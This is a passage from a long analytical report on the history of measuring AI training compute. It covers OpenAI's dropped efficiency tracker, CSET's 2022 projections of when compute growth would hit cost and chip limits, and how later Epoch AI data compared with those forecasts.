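A simpler explanation for the neglected tracker is that OpenAI had more use for Foresight's research on scaling laws. The 2018 chart showed how quickly compute had grown, but not how much the extra compute had improved the models. To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure how well each performs, and fit a curve that predicts the performance of a larger one. A company can use that prediction to decide whether to pay for a very large training run, while a record of how other people's image networks had become more efficient is much less useful to it.

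Hernandez saw the two kinds of research as closely related. He told Koehler and colleagues that researchers could scale up an old design with more compute and compare its performance with a current one's. This would give a more complete measure of algorithmic progress than his efficiency study, which measured only how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet. He later published his own scaling-laws paper, on how well models trained on one kind of data perform on another.

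The same few people, including Amodei and Brown, were also busy with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in the same month it announced the tracker. The team had just found that bigger language models improved predictably, so collecting more results on a 2012 image test must have looked like a low priority.

This explanation fits the dates best, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI had already published the scaling-laws paper when it promised the tracker, so at that point the team still expected to do both.

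OpenAI is much less likely to have stopped because others had taken over, since most of the outside work came later. As VentureBeat noted when OpenAI announced the tracker, scientists at the Allen Institute for AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington had already called in 2019 for research papers to report efficiency more often, alongside accuracy. Other proposals included a standard for the amount of computation per watt. These were ideas about how to judge AI systems, and none produced a running record of progress. Thompson and colleagues published their study the month after OpenAI last changed the tracker, and Sevilla asked for volunteers nine months after that.

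### Was there a handoff?

No known agreement transferred OpenAI's data, its tracker or the responsibility for updating them to CSET, Epoch or anyone else, so "handoff" is the wrong word for the change.

Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that Foresight was trying to produce good examples of measurement so that governments would begin to track some of the same things. He doubted that governments would take on the research that needed the most expertise, and expected OpenAI to do that part and give them the results. Instead, OpenAI stopped doing its part, and university researchers and volunteers took up the work.

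Independent researchers got some help from OpenAI's staff. Hernandez had discussed the 2018 results with Carey and Garfinkel, and Sastry helped Sevilla in 2021. OpenAI's published methods mattered more, because anyone could apply them to new models without permission. Much of the experience of using them, however, went to Anthropic, another company that trains large models.

The efficiency records took longer to move to another group than the compute figures did. Epoch AI now does the job that OpenAI had planned for its tracker. Epoch's *AI software progress* measures how quickly better algorithms, data and training techniques reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

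## Why did CSET argue in 2022 that compute growth could not continue?

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET argued that the compute used in the largest training runs could not stay for more than a few years on OpenAI's trendline, which doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, the largest run would soon cost more than the United States produced in a year and need more chips than the world's data centers held. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. Their report has the same main title as OpenAI's 2018 post.

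CSET is a Washington think tank that studies how new technologies affect national and international security. It opened in 2019 as part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, with $55 million from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy Project, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He recalled in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* that he had made high-stakes decisions about new technologies with less data and analysis than he would have liked. He wanted CSET to supply that analysis to his former colleagues in government.

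Before the compute report came out, CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff, and former employees were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Questions from policymakers help set its research agenda, according to its *Funding Policy*. Its researchers still regularly brief senior decision-makers (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

Lohn and Musser asked whether the growth in compute that OpenAI had measured could last, because the answer affected whether governments should spend money on computers or on people.

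### The cost of staying on the trendline

Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's compute trend line into the future and calculated what each point on it would cost, without collecting data on new models. They put their calculations online, and several specialists commented on the work, including Girish Sastry, who had co-written OpenAI's 2019 addendum.

CSET based its prices on Google's TPU v3, an AI chip that customers could rent over the internet and one of the cheapest options at the time. At its advertised top speed, the chip took about 57 hours to do one petaflop/s-day of work. This cost about $450, or about $8 an hour. The rent also covered buildings, cooling and maintenance staff.

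GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, which would have cost around $1.65 million at this price. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate. Li had made that estimate in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, published by the cloud company Lambda. Li assumed that an older chip, Nvidia's V100, would perform 28 trillion operations a second, a quarter of the 112 trillion it could theoretically reach with its specialized AI circuits. At that speed, a single V100 would have needed 355 years to train GPT-3. Li assumed a rent of $1.50 an hour. Lohn and Musser instead assumed 100% utilization, although they considered 30 to 50% the practical maximum. They deliberately chose low costs to avoid exaggerating how soon the trend would end.

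By the end of 2021, a model on the trendline would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. If prices stayed the same, the cost would double as fast as the compute:

cost = $450 million × 2^(months after December 2021 ÷ 3.4)

Lohn and Musser compared this with the cost of some very large projects:

| Benchmark | Cost | When a trendline model would cost as much |
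|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo program, one year at the same share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US GDP | about $26 trillion | June 2026 |

The last date is easy to check. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2019, and growth of 3% a year would bring it to about $26 trillion by mid-2026. Going from $450 million to $26 trillion is an increase of about 58,000 times, or nearly 16 doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling, that takes four and a half years.

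June 2026 was an upper limit because continuing the trend to that point would have required spending the entire US GDP on one model. Lohn and Musser thought that even spending as much as the search for the Higgs boson cost was improbable in the near term, so they expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest. That forecast relied on their judgment of what anyone would be willing to pay, which could not be calculated from the trend. On CSET's figures, the trend would have reached Carey's $20 billion limit for a company in mid-2023 and the $200 billion limit for the US government in mid-2024.

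Errors in the price have little effect on these dates. If GPT-3 cost $4.6 million instead of $1.65 million, every cost rises 2.8-fold, but the trend passes US GDP only five months earlier. The doubling time matters much more, and Lohn and Musser took it unchanged from OpenAI. If compute had doubled every six months from the same starting point, the cost would not have passed US GDP until around the end of 2029. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute per model could keep growing at its current, slower rate until around 2030 without running into fundamental limits on chip manufacturing or energy.

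### Why cheaper chips barely helped

Lohn and Musser then dropped the assumption that prices would stay the same. If the amount of compute that a dollar buys doubles every T months, the cost of a trendline model doubles every 1 ÷ (1/3.4 − 1/T) months. Even a rapid fall in prices makes little difference, because 1/T is small compared with 1/3.4:

| Compute per dollar doubles | Cost of a trendline model doubles | Cost passes US GDP |
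|---|---|---|
| Never | every 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Every four years | every 3.7 months | November 2026 |
| Every two years | every 4.0 months | May 2027 |
| Every year | every 4.7 months | by the end of the decade |

If prices begin to fall at the end of 2021, the formula gives delays of about four and nine months for the two middle rows, while CSET reported five and 11. The figures match if prices begin to fall at the end of 2020 instead.

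Lohn and Musser found surprisingly little research on the price of computation. Their best figures suggested that compute per dollar had doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s, but only every three to five years over the past decade. They warned that much of the data was outdated or of dubious quality, but used it because even large errors would not change their conclusion.

CSET also pointed out that the price of computing seemed to have stopped falling. Amazon had charged the same for its cloud GPUs since at least 2017, and Google since at least 2019. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017.

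The 5% figure makes progress look slower than it was, because it is based on 32-bit calculations. GPT-3 used 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory and allow faster calculation. At 16 bits, the A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, against 112 trillion for the V100. Lohn and Musser quoted Google prices of $2.94 an hour for the A100 and $2.48 for the V100, so the A100 offered about 2.4 times as much compute per dollar. If the V100's price was also $2.48 in 2017, compute per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, within the range they tested.

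Lohn and Musser knew that lower precision had made new chips two to three times faster at training. They doubted that such gains could continue for long, because AI performance suffers when the numbers become too imprecise.

### Running out of chips

A large enough budget would not help if there were too few chips to buy. In 2021 a global shortage was holding up the production of cars, phones and game consoles, and GPUs were selling for two or three times their retail price. Lohn and Musser therefore estimated how many AI chips reached data centers each year. Nvidia had 15.23% of the 123 million GPUs that manufacturers shipped in the second quarter of 2021, and data centers brought in 37% of its revenue. Nvidia also reportedly made 80% of the AI chips in data centers:

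123 million × 15.23% × 4 quarters ≈ 75 million Nvidia GPUs a year

75 million × 37% ≈ 28 million Nvidia GPUs going to data centers

28 million ÷ 80% ≈ 35 million AI chips of all makes

The result is almost certainly too high. Data-center chips cost far more than gaming chips, so 37% of Nvidia's revenue was a much smaller share of the chips it sold. Many data-center chips were also better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Lohn and Musser acknowledged both problems but thought the estimate did not need to be precise, because even a large error would change their dates only slightly.

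They assumed that a chip lasts three years, so data centers would hold about 105 million at a time. They also assumed that each chip performs 163 trillion operations a second, the speed Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) measured on A100s in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. Together, these chips could perform about 19 billion petaflop/s-days of computation in three years. The trendline would reach that total in December 2025, when training a single model would require every AI chip in the data centers for three years.

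If the world had ten times as many chips, the date would come only about a year later, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 11 months. With a tenth as many, it would come about a year sooner.

No developer could have used all of the world's AI chips, so the practical limit would have arrived much earlier. A developer using 1% of the chips for three months could have performed about 15 million petaflop/s-days of computation. The trendline would have passed that level in early 2023.

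### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

Budgets and chip supply still allowed for much larger models than GPT-3. Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate the minimum compute such models would need. A model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year at a cost of about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which a national government could afford. It would use only about 0.2% of the AI chips that went into data centers each year.

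But such a model was too big for any single chip, so developers would have to split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Lohn and Musser thought managing this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to building larger models.

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. After each batch, the chips combine their corrections so the copies stay identical.

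By 2021 the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Smith, Patwary and colleagues calculated in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) that training takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter. Megatron-Turing, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and so needed over 10 terabytes. An A100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model would fill more than 130 of them before storing any intermediate results.

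Data parallelism is also limited because the number of copies of the model cannot exceed the number of examples in a batch, and very large batches can make the model worse. GPT-3's batch size was 1,536, according to Narayanan and colleagues, but training the model in a reasonable time took roughly 10,000 GPUs.

Developers therefore also divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the network's layers and passes its results to the next group. Chips near the end of the pipeline wait for the first results to arrive, and those near the start run out of work before the batch is finished. If a batch consists of m pieces and the pipeline has p stages, the chips are busy for this share of the time:

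m ÷ (m + p − 1)

In a pipeline with 35 stages and each batch split into 140 pieces, the chips are busy 80% of the time. Adding stages makes room for a larger model but leaves the chips idle for longer, unless each batch is split into more pieces.

In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations of a single layer. They must exchange results several times per layer, so the method works well only among chips in the same server, where connections are very fast.

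The developers of Megatron-Turing used all three methods. Eight GPUs in one server shared each layer, and a sequence of 35 servers held the 105 layers, so one copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs. The developers ran several copies at the same time, each on different data.

Lohn and Musser wrote that training used 4,480 GPUs and eight copies of the model, but eight copies would occupy only 2,240 GPUs. Their figure of 4,480 is apparently the size of the whole computer, Nvidia's Selene, which had 560 servers with eight GPUs each. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* gives speeds for 280, 350 and 420 of these servers, enough for eight, 10 and 12 copies.

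Each GPU worked more slowly when training was spread across more of them. On 2,240 GPUs, each performed 126 trillion operations a second. On 3,360 GPUs, each performed 113 trillion, so 50% more GPUs made training only 35% faster. If each piece of a batch was a single example, the formula for idle time accounts for about half of the drop in speed per GPU.

Narayanan and colleagues had more encouraging results because they increased the model and batch sizes along with the number of GPUs. Speed per GPU rose from 137 trillion operations a second for a small model on 32 GPUs to 163 trillion for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072. Larger models involve larger matrix multiplications, which use more of each GPU's capacity.

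They also showed how much training time depended on software. They compared training times for a model of GPT-3's size using their combined method and ZeRO-3, a rival method that they ran without splitting up the model's calculations. Increasing the number of GPUs from 384 to 1,536 shortened training from 84 days to 23 with the combined method, but only from 90 days to 74 with ZeRO-3.

Good engineering could overcome most of the communication problem up to about 3,000 GPUs. Staying on the trendline would have required a million-petaflop/s-day model in late 2021. At the speed that Narayanan and colleagues measured, training it in three months would have taken about 68,000 GPUs, and training its successor a year later would have taken nearly 800,000. Lohn and Musser cited experts who doubted that developers could split transformers across many more chips than they were already using. Unlike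 the other two limits, this one had no projected date, because nobody knew how far better software could raise it.

### Signs that growth had already slowed

Lohn and Musser thought the largest models were already falling behind the trendline, although the limits on money and chips had not yet been reached. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, the trendline predicted a model trained with 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, more than five times what GPT-3 used.

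CSET considered it impossible to calculate the total compute used to train Megatron-Turing because the developers had not said how long training took. It instead used a trillion-parameter model that Narayanan and colleagues had estimated would take 84 days to train on 3,072 GPUs. Training that model would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $19 million at Google's prices. If a developer had released such a model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trendline.

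OpenAI's method of counting operations does not require the training time, however. Microsoft stated that Megatron-Turing had trained on 270 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. With about two operations per parameter for each token, and the usual factor of 3 for the two passes, the total is:

530 billion parameters × 270 billion tokens × 6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 10,000 petaflop/s-days

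The table compares these figures with the trendline, using Lohn and Musser's value for the end of 2021 to calculate the October figures:

| Model | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Trendline | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,600 | 20,000 | 8 months |
| Trillion-parameter model (hypothetical) | October 2021 | 42,000 | about 580,000 | 13 months |
| Megatron-Turing | October 2021 | about 10,000 | about 580,000 | 20 months |

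The evidence for a slowdown was therefore stronger than Lohn and Musser realized. The stand-in also looks slightly too large, because Narayanan and colleagues counted an extra forward pass, which is run to save memory. OpenAI's method leaves out that pass, which would make the total about 31,500 petaflop/s-days.

Elsewhere in the report, Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. This is hard to reconcile with how far GPT-3 fell below the trend line. By their figure, GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is about 19 doublings in a little over seven and a half years, or one every 4.75 months. Nine months before the report, Lyzhov had concluded that the trend ended around 2018.

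Lohn and Musser considered another explanation for the lack of a much larger model. OpenAI seemed to have turned from building GPT-3's successor to adapting GPT-3 for products, such as the programming tool Codex. Adapting a trained model takes far less compute than training a new one, so a company might spend less on compute even if it could afford more.

### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

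Lohn and Musser thought better algorithms were unlikely to compensate for slower growth in compute and keep AI improving as quickly as before. They relied on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months. By 2018, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the original compute, but the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over the same period.

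That is about 4.6 doublings from efficiency and 18 from compute. Past progress already included the efficiency gains, so algorithms would have to improve faster than before to replace lost growth in compute. If compute had slowed to the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, efficiency would have had to double about every three months instead of every 16 to keep the combined rate the same.

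Lohn and Musser partly acknowledged a weakness in this comparison. The 25-fold gain applies to a single image-recognition task, and efficiency improves at different rates in different areas. In some areas, efficiency had improved as fast as compute grew for short periods. But sustaining an average rate five times as fast for years would have been extraordinary.

Lohn and Musser expected some help from mixture-of-experts models, which combine many smaller networks. Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had used this design to build models with more than a trillion parameters, using less compute than a single network of that size would need. But Lohn and Musser thought such models were less capable in any one area than the largest single networks. They considered quantum computers and chips modeled on the brain too far off to matter before the trend reached its limits.

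CSET also expected researchers to concentrate more on specific problems. Its main example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs. CSET put the training cost at tens of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for GPT-3.

### Advice to governments

Lohn and Musser's first recommendation was to invest in talent instead of just trying to outspend rivals on compute. They wanted the US government to expand AI and computer science education, issue more H-1B visas (work permits for skilled foreigners) to AI researchers, and make the country more attractive to immigrants. They reasoned that it takes more expertise to improve algorithms or coordinate thousands of chips than to buy hardware.

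The experiments by Narayanan and colleagues support part of this argument. On 1,536 GPUs, the better software trained a model three times as fast, which saved as much time as tripling the hardware could have. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* later cited a survey of more than 400 AI researchers as evidence that talent probably constrained most of them more than compute did.

But the cost argument is a weaker reason to spend less on compute. It showed that nobody could stay on the trendline for long, but a rich company or government could still spend far more than its rivals. The National Ignition Facility cost about 2,000 times as much as Lohn and Musser's figure for GPT-3. And most researchers never train the largest models, so a survey of the whole field is weak evidence of what limits those who do.

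The second recommendation was about the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a planned program to give US researchers computing power, data and training. In June 2021, the White House had announced a task force to design it. Lohn and Musser wanted the program to provide compute, especially for academics and students, but doubted that it could match the largest research centers. They recommended that it put more effort into teaching people to use efficient algorithms and run large computer systems, and into bringing AI researchers together with specialists in fields such as distributed computing. OpenAI had earlier called for more academic funding, and CSET added that money for compute would not be enough without the skills to use it.

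Lohn and Musser also wanted more researchers to have access to the largest models. If only a few companies or governments could afford to train them, and did not share them, everyone else would find it harder to study or improve them. This concern did not depend on an imminent slowdown, because fewer organizations would be able to pay as costs kept rising. They recommended that governments encourage developers to give vetted researchers access, but recognized that some models could be dangerous if misused. They did not think a fixed rule could settle when a developer should release or withhold a model.

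## Which parts of CSET's argument held up?

Lohn and Musser were right that the compute used in the largest training runs could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. They were only partly right that AI progress would therefore have to rely less on added compute and more on better algorithms and narrower applications, because developers kept adding compute at a slower but still very fast rate.

### Growth after 2021

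At the end of 2021, a model on the trendline would have needed about a million petaflop/s-days, or nearly 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to reach even 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The largest known training run as of September 2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trendline passed that level in September 2022 and had reached about 1,000 times that level by the time Grok 4 came out.

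Even today's largest known data center could not have kept up with the trendline. It has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. At 40% utilization, the data center could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 operations in three months, a total the trendline passed in August 2023.

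Compute still grew rapidly. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, or one doubling every 5.8 months. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 3,000 over five years, compared with about 200,000 if it doubled every 3.4 months.

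CSET's timing was less accurate. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, but GPT-3 was far below the trendline, which suggests that the trend had already broken. They may have called the trend "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3 because a fivefold gap looks small on a chart that covers almost six powers of ten. Because of the gap, their cost projection began at a level of spending that no developer had reached.

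### When would one model cost as much as US GDP?

A projection that starts from GPT-3 avoids this problem. If GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in mid-2020, the cost of the largest model would have to double 22.4 times to reach $26 trillion, the GDP figure behind CSET's date of June 2026. If the price per unit of compute stays fixed, the cost doubles as fast as the amount of compute used.

However, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years. The table shows when the cost would pass $26 trillion with and without that improvement. Sevilla and colleagues found the 5.7-month doubling time for notable models since 2010 and the 9.9-month doubling time for the largest models since late 2015.

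| Compute doubles every | Date at fixed prices | Date if compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | late 2026 | autumn 2027 |
| 5.2 months | early 2030 | early 2032 |
| 5.7 months | early 2031 | 2033 |
| 9.9 months | end of 2038 | early 2048 |

With the original 3.4-month doubling time, cheaper chips delay the crossing by only about ten months. Using one of the slower doubling times instead delays it by about three to 12 years, even at fixed chip prices. CSET's date therefore depended mostly on a growth rate that it took from OpenAI and did not remeasure.

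CSET's finding that chip prices hardly matter therefore holds only if compute grows very fast. If compute instead doubles every 9.9 months, the same fall in prices delays the crossing by about nine years.

In *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI agreed with Carey and with Lohn and Musser that compute could not keep growing much faster than Moore's law for many years. But it repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time and found that growth could continue for about 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on how quickly chips improved. It gave the eight-year case a weight of 75%.

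Epoch AI's median projection for the largest model of 2025 was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below the trendline's level for the end of 2021. Grok 4 used about six times the median projection and more than three times the upper end of the projected range.

### What chips and training cost

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu based their estimate of 2.5 years on two combined datasets covering 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The 95% confidence interval was 2.2 to 2.7 years, which is shorter than the three to five years that Lohn and Musser had found for the past decade but within the range they tested.

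The rate varied with the choice of chips. The doubling time was 2.1 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning and almost three years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI thought the faster rate might partly reflect laboratories switching to better chips, rather than the chips themselves improving faster.

Prices have fallen faster since then. In an analysis of chip sales, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. But it rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The stall in prices that Lohn and Musser noticed after 2017 may have been a similar pause between chip generations.

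Epoch AI's measure multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in them, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that without such an adjustment, comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones makes progress look nearly twice as fast. It also describes continued gains from lower precision as implausible, as Lohn and Musser had warned.

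Research on training costs at first seemed to support CSET's expectation that spending would slow. In January 2023, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that training costs across 25 large-scale systems had risen only about 1.6-fold a year since late 2015. He called this consistent with the direction of CSET's prediction, but noted that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two very expensive systems from early in the period, made later growth look slow.

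In a larger study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown faster. They examined 41 models that had each been among the ten with the most training compute at release. The cost of the final training run had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

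Cottier and colleagues calculated how much value the hardware lost during each training run and added the cost of electricity. For GPT-4 this came to $40 million, although the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. As a check, they repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices, as CSET had used. The resulting estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate. Rental prices were therefore a reasonable basis for CSET's dates, but less reliable for the cost of a single model.

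By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other estimates, since spending 3.5 times as much money, with 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, buys about 5.2 times as much compute.

Total spending on AI has also exceeded some of CSET's benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, more than twice CSET's figure of $450 billion for a year of the Apollo program. But CSET asked how much anyone would pay to train one model, and this spending is on chips and data centers for training and running many models.

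### The hypothetical GPT-4

Lohn and Musser used the name "GPT-4" for a hypothetical model with 17.5 trillion parameters. They expected it to need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost about $200 million. OpenAI did not disclose the size or compute of the real GPT-4, so outsiders had to estimate both.

*Scaling AI*, a later CSET report (Lohn, 2023), started from OpenAI's statement that it had spent $100 million. Depending on the discount, that would have rented 24 to 69 million hours on A100 chips, enough for 1.4 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 166,000 to 470,000 petaflop/s-days. CSET's earlier figure is near the top of that range. The $200 million figure was too high, at twice OpenAI's figure and five times Cottier and colleagues' estimate. Stanford's AI Index estimated $78 million, according to The Decoder.

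The number of parameters was much further off. Lohn calculated that GPT-4 would have 327 to 550 billion parameters if OpenAI had trained it as a single network, at least 30 times fewer than the hypothetical model. He thought GPT-4 was probably a combination of smaller networks.

Lohn and Musser had used OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, which favored very large models trained on relatively little data. In March 2022, two months after their report, DeepMind described Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed much larger ones because it was trained on more data. Developers then began building smaller models and training them longer.

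### Did progress rely less on added compute?

Chinchilla was the kind of algorithmic advance that Lohn and Musser had expected to become more important. They had treated better algorithms mainly as a way to make up for slower growth in compute, but Chinchilla also gave developers a reason to buy more compute. Lohn estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million by the old method and $650 million by the new one, though the second model would be much more capable.

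In *Scaling AI*, Lohn tested for a slowdown again, this time using Epoch AI's dataset and keeping only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. A curve that bends toward slower growth fitted these models far better than a straight line. By one standard statistical test, the odds that the straight line was the better description were one in 50 million. This was stronger evidence than CSET had in 2022, when it relied on OpenAI's line and a few newer models. However, AlphaGo Zero probably makes the bend look sharper than it is, as it did in Lyzhov's comparison.

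Lohn also thought developers were losing interest in larger models. He pointed out that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He also found it believable that the company was not training GPT-5. If the pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have come out in 2028, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, less than 900 days after GPT-4.

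Lohn also argued that extra compute brought diminishing returns. He used OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems to estimate that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of them, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model 91%. Someone had already reached a record 94.4% by adapting GPT-4, which suggested that ingenuity could achieve more than scale. But the two results are not quite comparable, because Lohn's curve came from just 23 problems of similar difficulty and the record was probably for the full test. GPT-4 without adaptation scored 67% on the full test.

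Lohn's data on demand came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In July 2023, the smallest version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, had 25 times as many downloads as a version with about nine times as many parameters. This shows that many developers preferred models they could run cheaply. The download counts are weak evidence about demand for the most powerful models, because most of those could not be downloaded.

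CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about what they needed. It ran the survey in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and published the questionnaire and analysis code but not the individual answers, according to its *Compute Survey 2022*. In its 2023 report, CSET found that more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects to pursue. Researchers in universities and companies gave similar answers, but those who used the most compute worried more about access to it.

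According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 59% of respondents said compute, out of five factors, had contributed most to progress in the field as a whole over the previous decade. Only 40% expected it to contribute most over the next one, and many chose algorithms instead. CSET warned that researchers might be overestimating the importance of their own work. More than three quarters of respondents cited a lack of compute as a reason for revising projects, so compute still mattered to people who never trained a record-setting model.

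The survey showed what the field expected rather than what later drove progress. Musser, its lead author, argued in The Hill for fitting policy to the whole field, "not just to a few important but anomalous language models." That argument is a good reason not to base all research funding on the needs of the largest developers, but developers have since put most of their money into such language models.

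For those models, Epoch AI considers scale the main cause of progress. Lohn estimates that GPT-4, for example, used less than half the compute that the trendline had predicted for the end of 2021, but still about 45 to 130 times as much as GPT-3.

CSET's argument about chip supply could still apply to the slower trend. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer, but Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, training compute could keep growing fivefold a year only if the largest run's share of new chips doubled every year. If that share started at 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

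## How did the group that became Epoch build its compute dataset, and why did it find slower growth?

Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and volunteers built the dataset by reading AI papers and entering each model's details in a public spreadsheet. In February 2022, Sevilla, Villalobos and four co-authors used it to estimate that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, while OpenAI had found a doubling every 3.4 months. Their estimate was almost the same as OpenAI's for the years OpenAI had studied. They found slower growth overall mostly because they added models released after 2017.

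### From model size to compute

Sevilla, a Spanish researcher, was in his mid-twenties when the project began (Henshall, 2024, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*). He later recalled being frustrated that people discussed AI progress without numbers, although there were already enough systems to study (Filan, 2024, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*). He and Villalobos started a list of about a hundred important papers, with the size of each model and the resources used to train it.

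The group had more than 100 entries in its dataset when it asked for volunteers in *Parameter count of ML systems through time*. It wanted at least one system for every year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field of AI. Anyone who could calculate an image network's parameter count from its design was qualified to help.

In June 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the parameter study, which covered 139 systems. They estimated the growth rates by eye, according to Epoch AI's copy of the study. From 2000, parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months in every field they studied. Between 2016 and 2018, growth sped up in language models, whose parameter counts doubled every four to eight months. They saw no jump around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, began to beat other methods.

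Parameters are easy to count, but the counts are hard to compare because some designs have a huge number of parameters and spend little computation on each one. The largest model in the study was a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters, almost 70 times as many as GPT-3. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón thought that training compute and the amount of data were arguably better measures, and planned to add both. They offered $5 for every mistake found or system added, up to $600 in total. On 1 July Sevilla (2021), in *[Link post] Parameter counts in Machine Learning*, invited more people to join weekly meetings and read assigned papers.

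Lennart Heim analyzed the compute figures that summer during a fellowship at Stanford. One of his two mentors, Ashwin Acharya, worked at CSET. Heim published the results in September 2021 in a series of posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*. The dataset then had compute estimates for 57 models, including the ones OpenAI had used and 28 released since. Heim found that compute doubled every 3.6 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, but every 6.2 months over the whole period from 2012 to mid-2021.

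The main result of the 2022 paper was therefore already visible five months earlier, but Heim did not try to explain it. When a reader of the series summary asked why his figure differed from OpenAI's, he answered that the difference probably came from both different criteria for including models and a real slowdown.

He also counted only three models that had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero: GPT-3, Google's chatbot Meena and AlphaStar. A few months earlier, Lyzhov and his readers had estimated that AlphaStar used much less compute than AlphaGo Zero, so estimates for a single model could still differ enough to change the ranking of the largest models.

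### The paper came before the organization

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* had six authors, each at a different institution in Britain, Germany, Spain or the United States. None listed an AI company as an employer. They thanked Hernandez, Sastry and Clark, who had worked on OpenAI's trend studies, as well as Garfinkel and Lyzhov.

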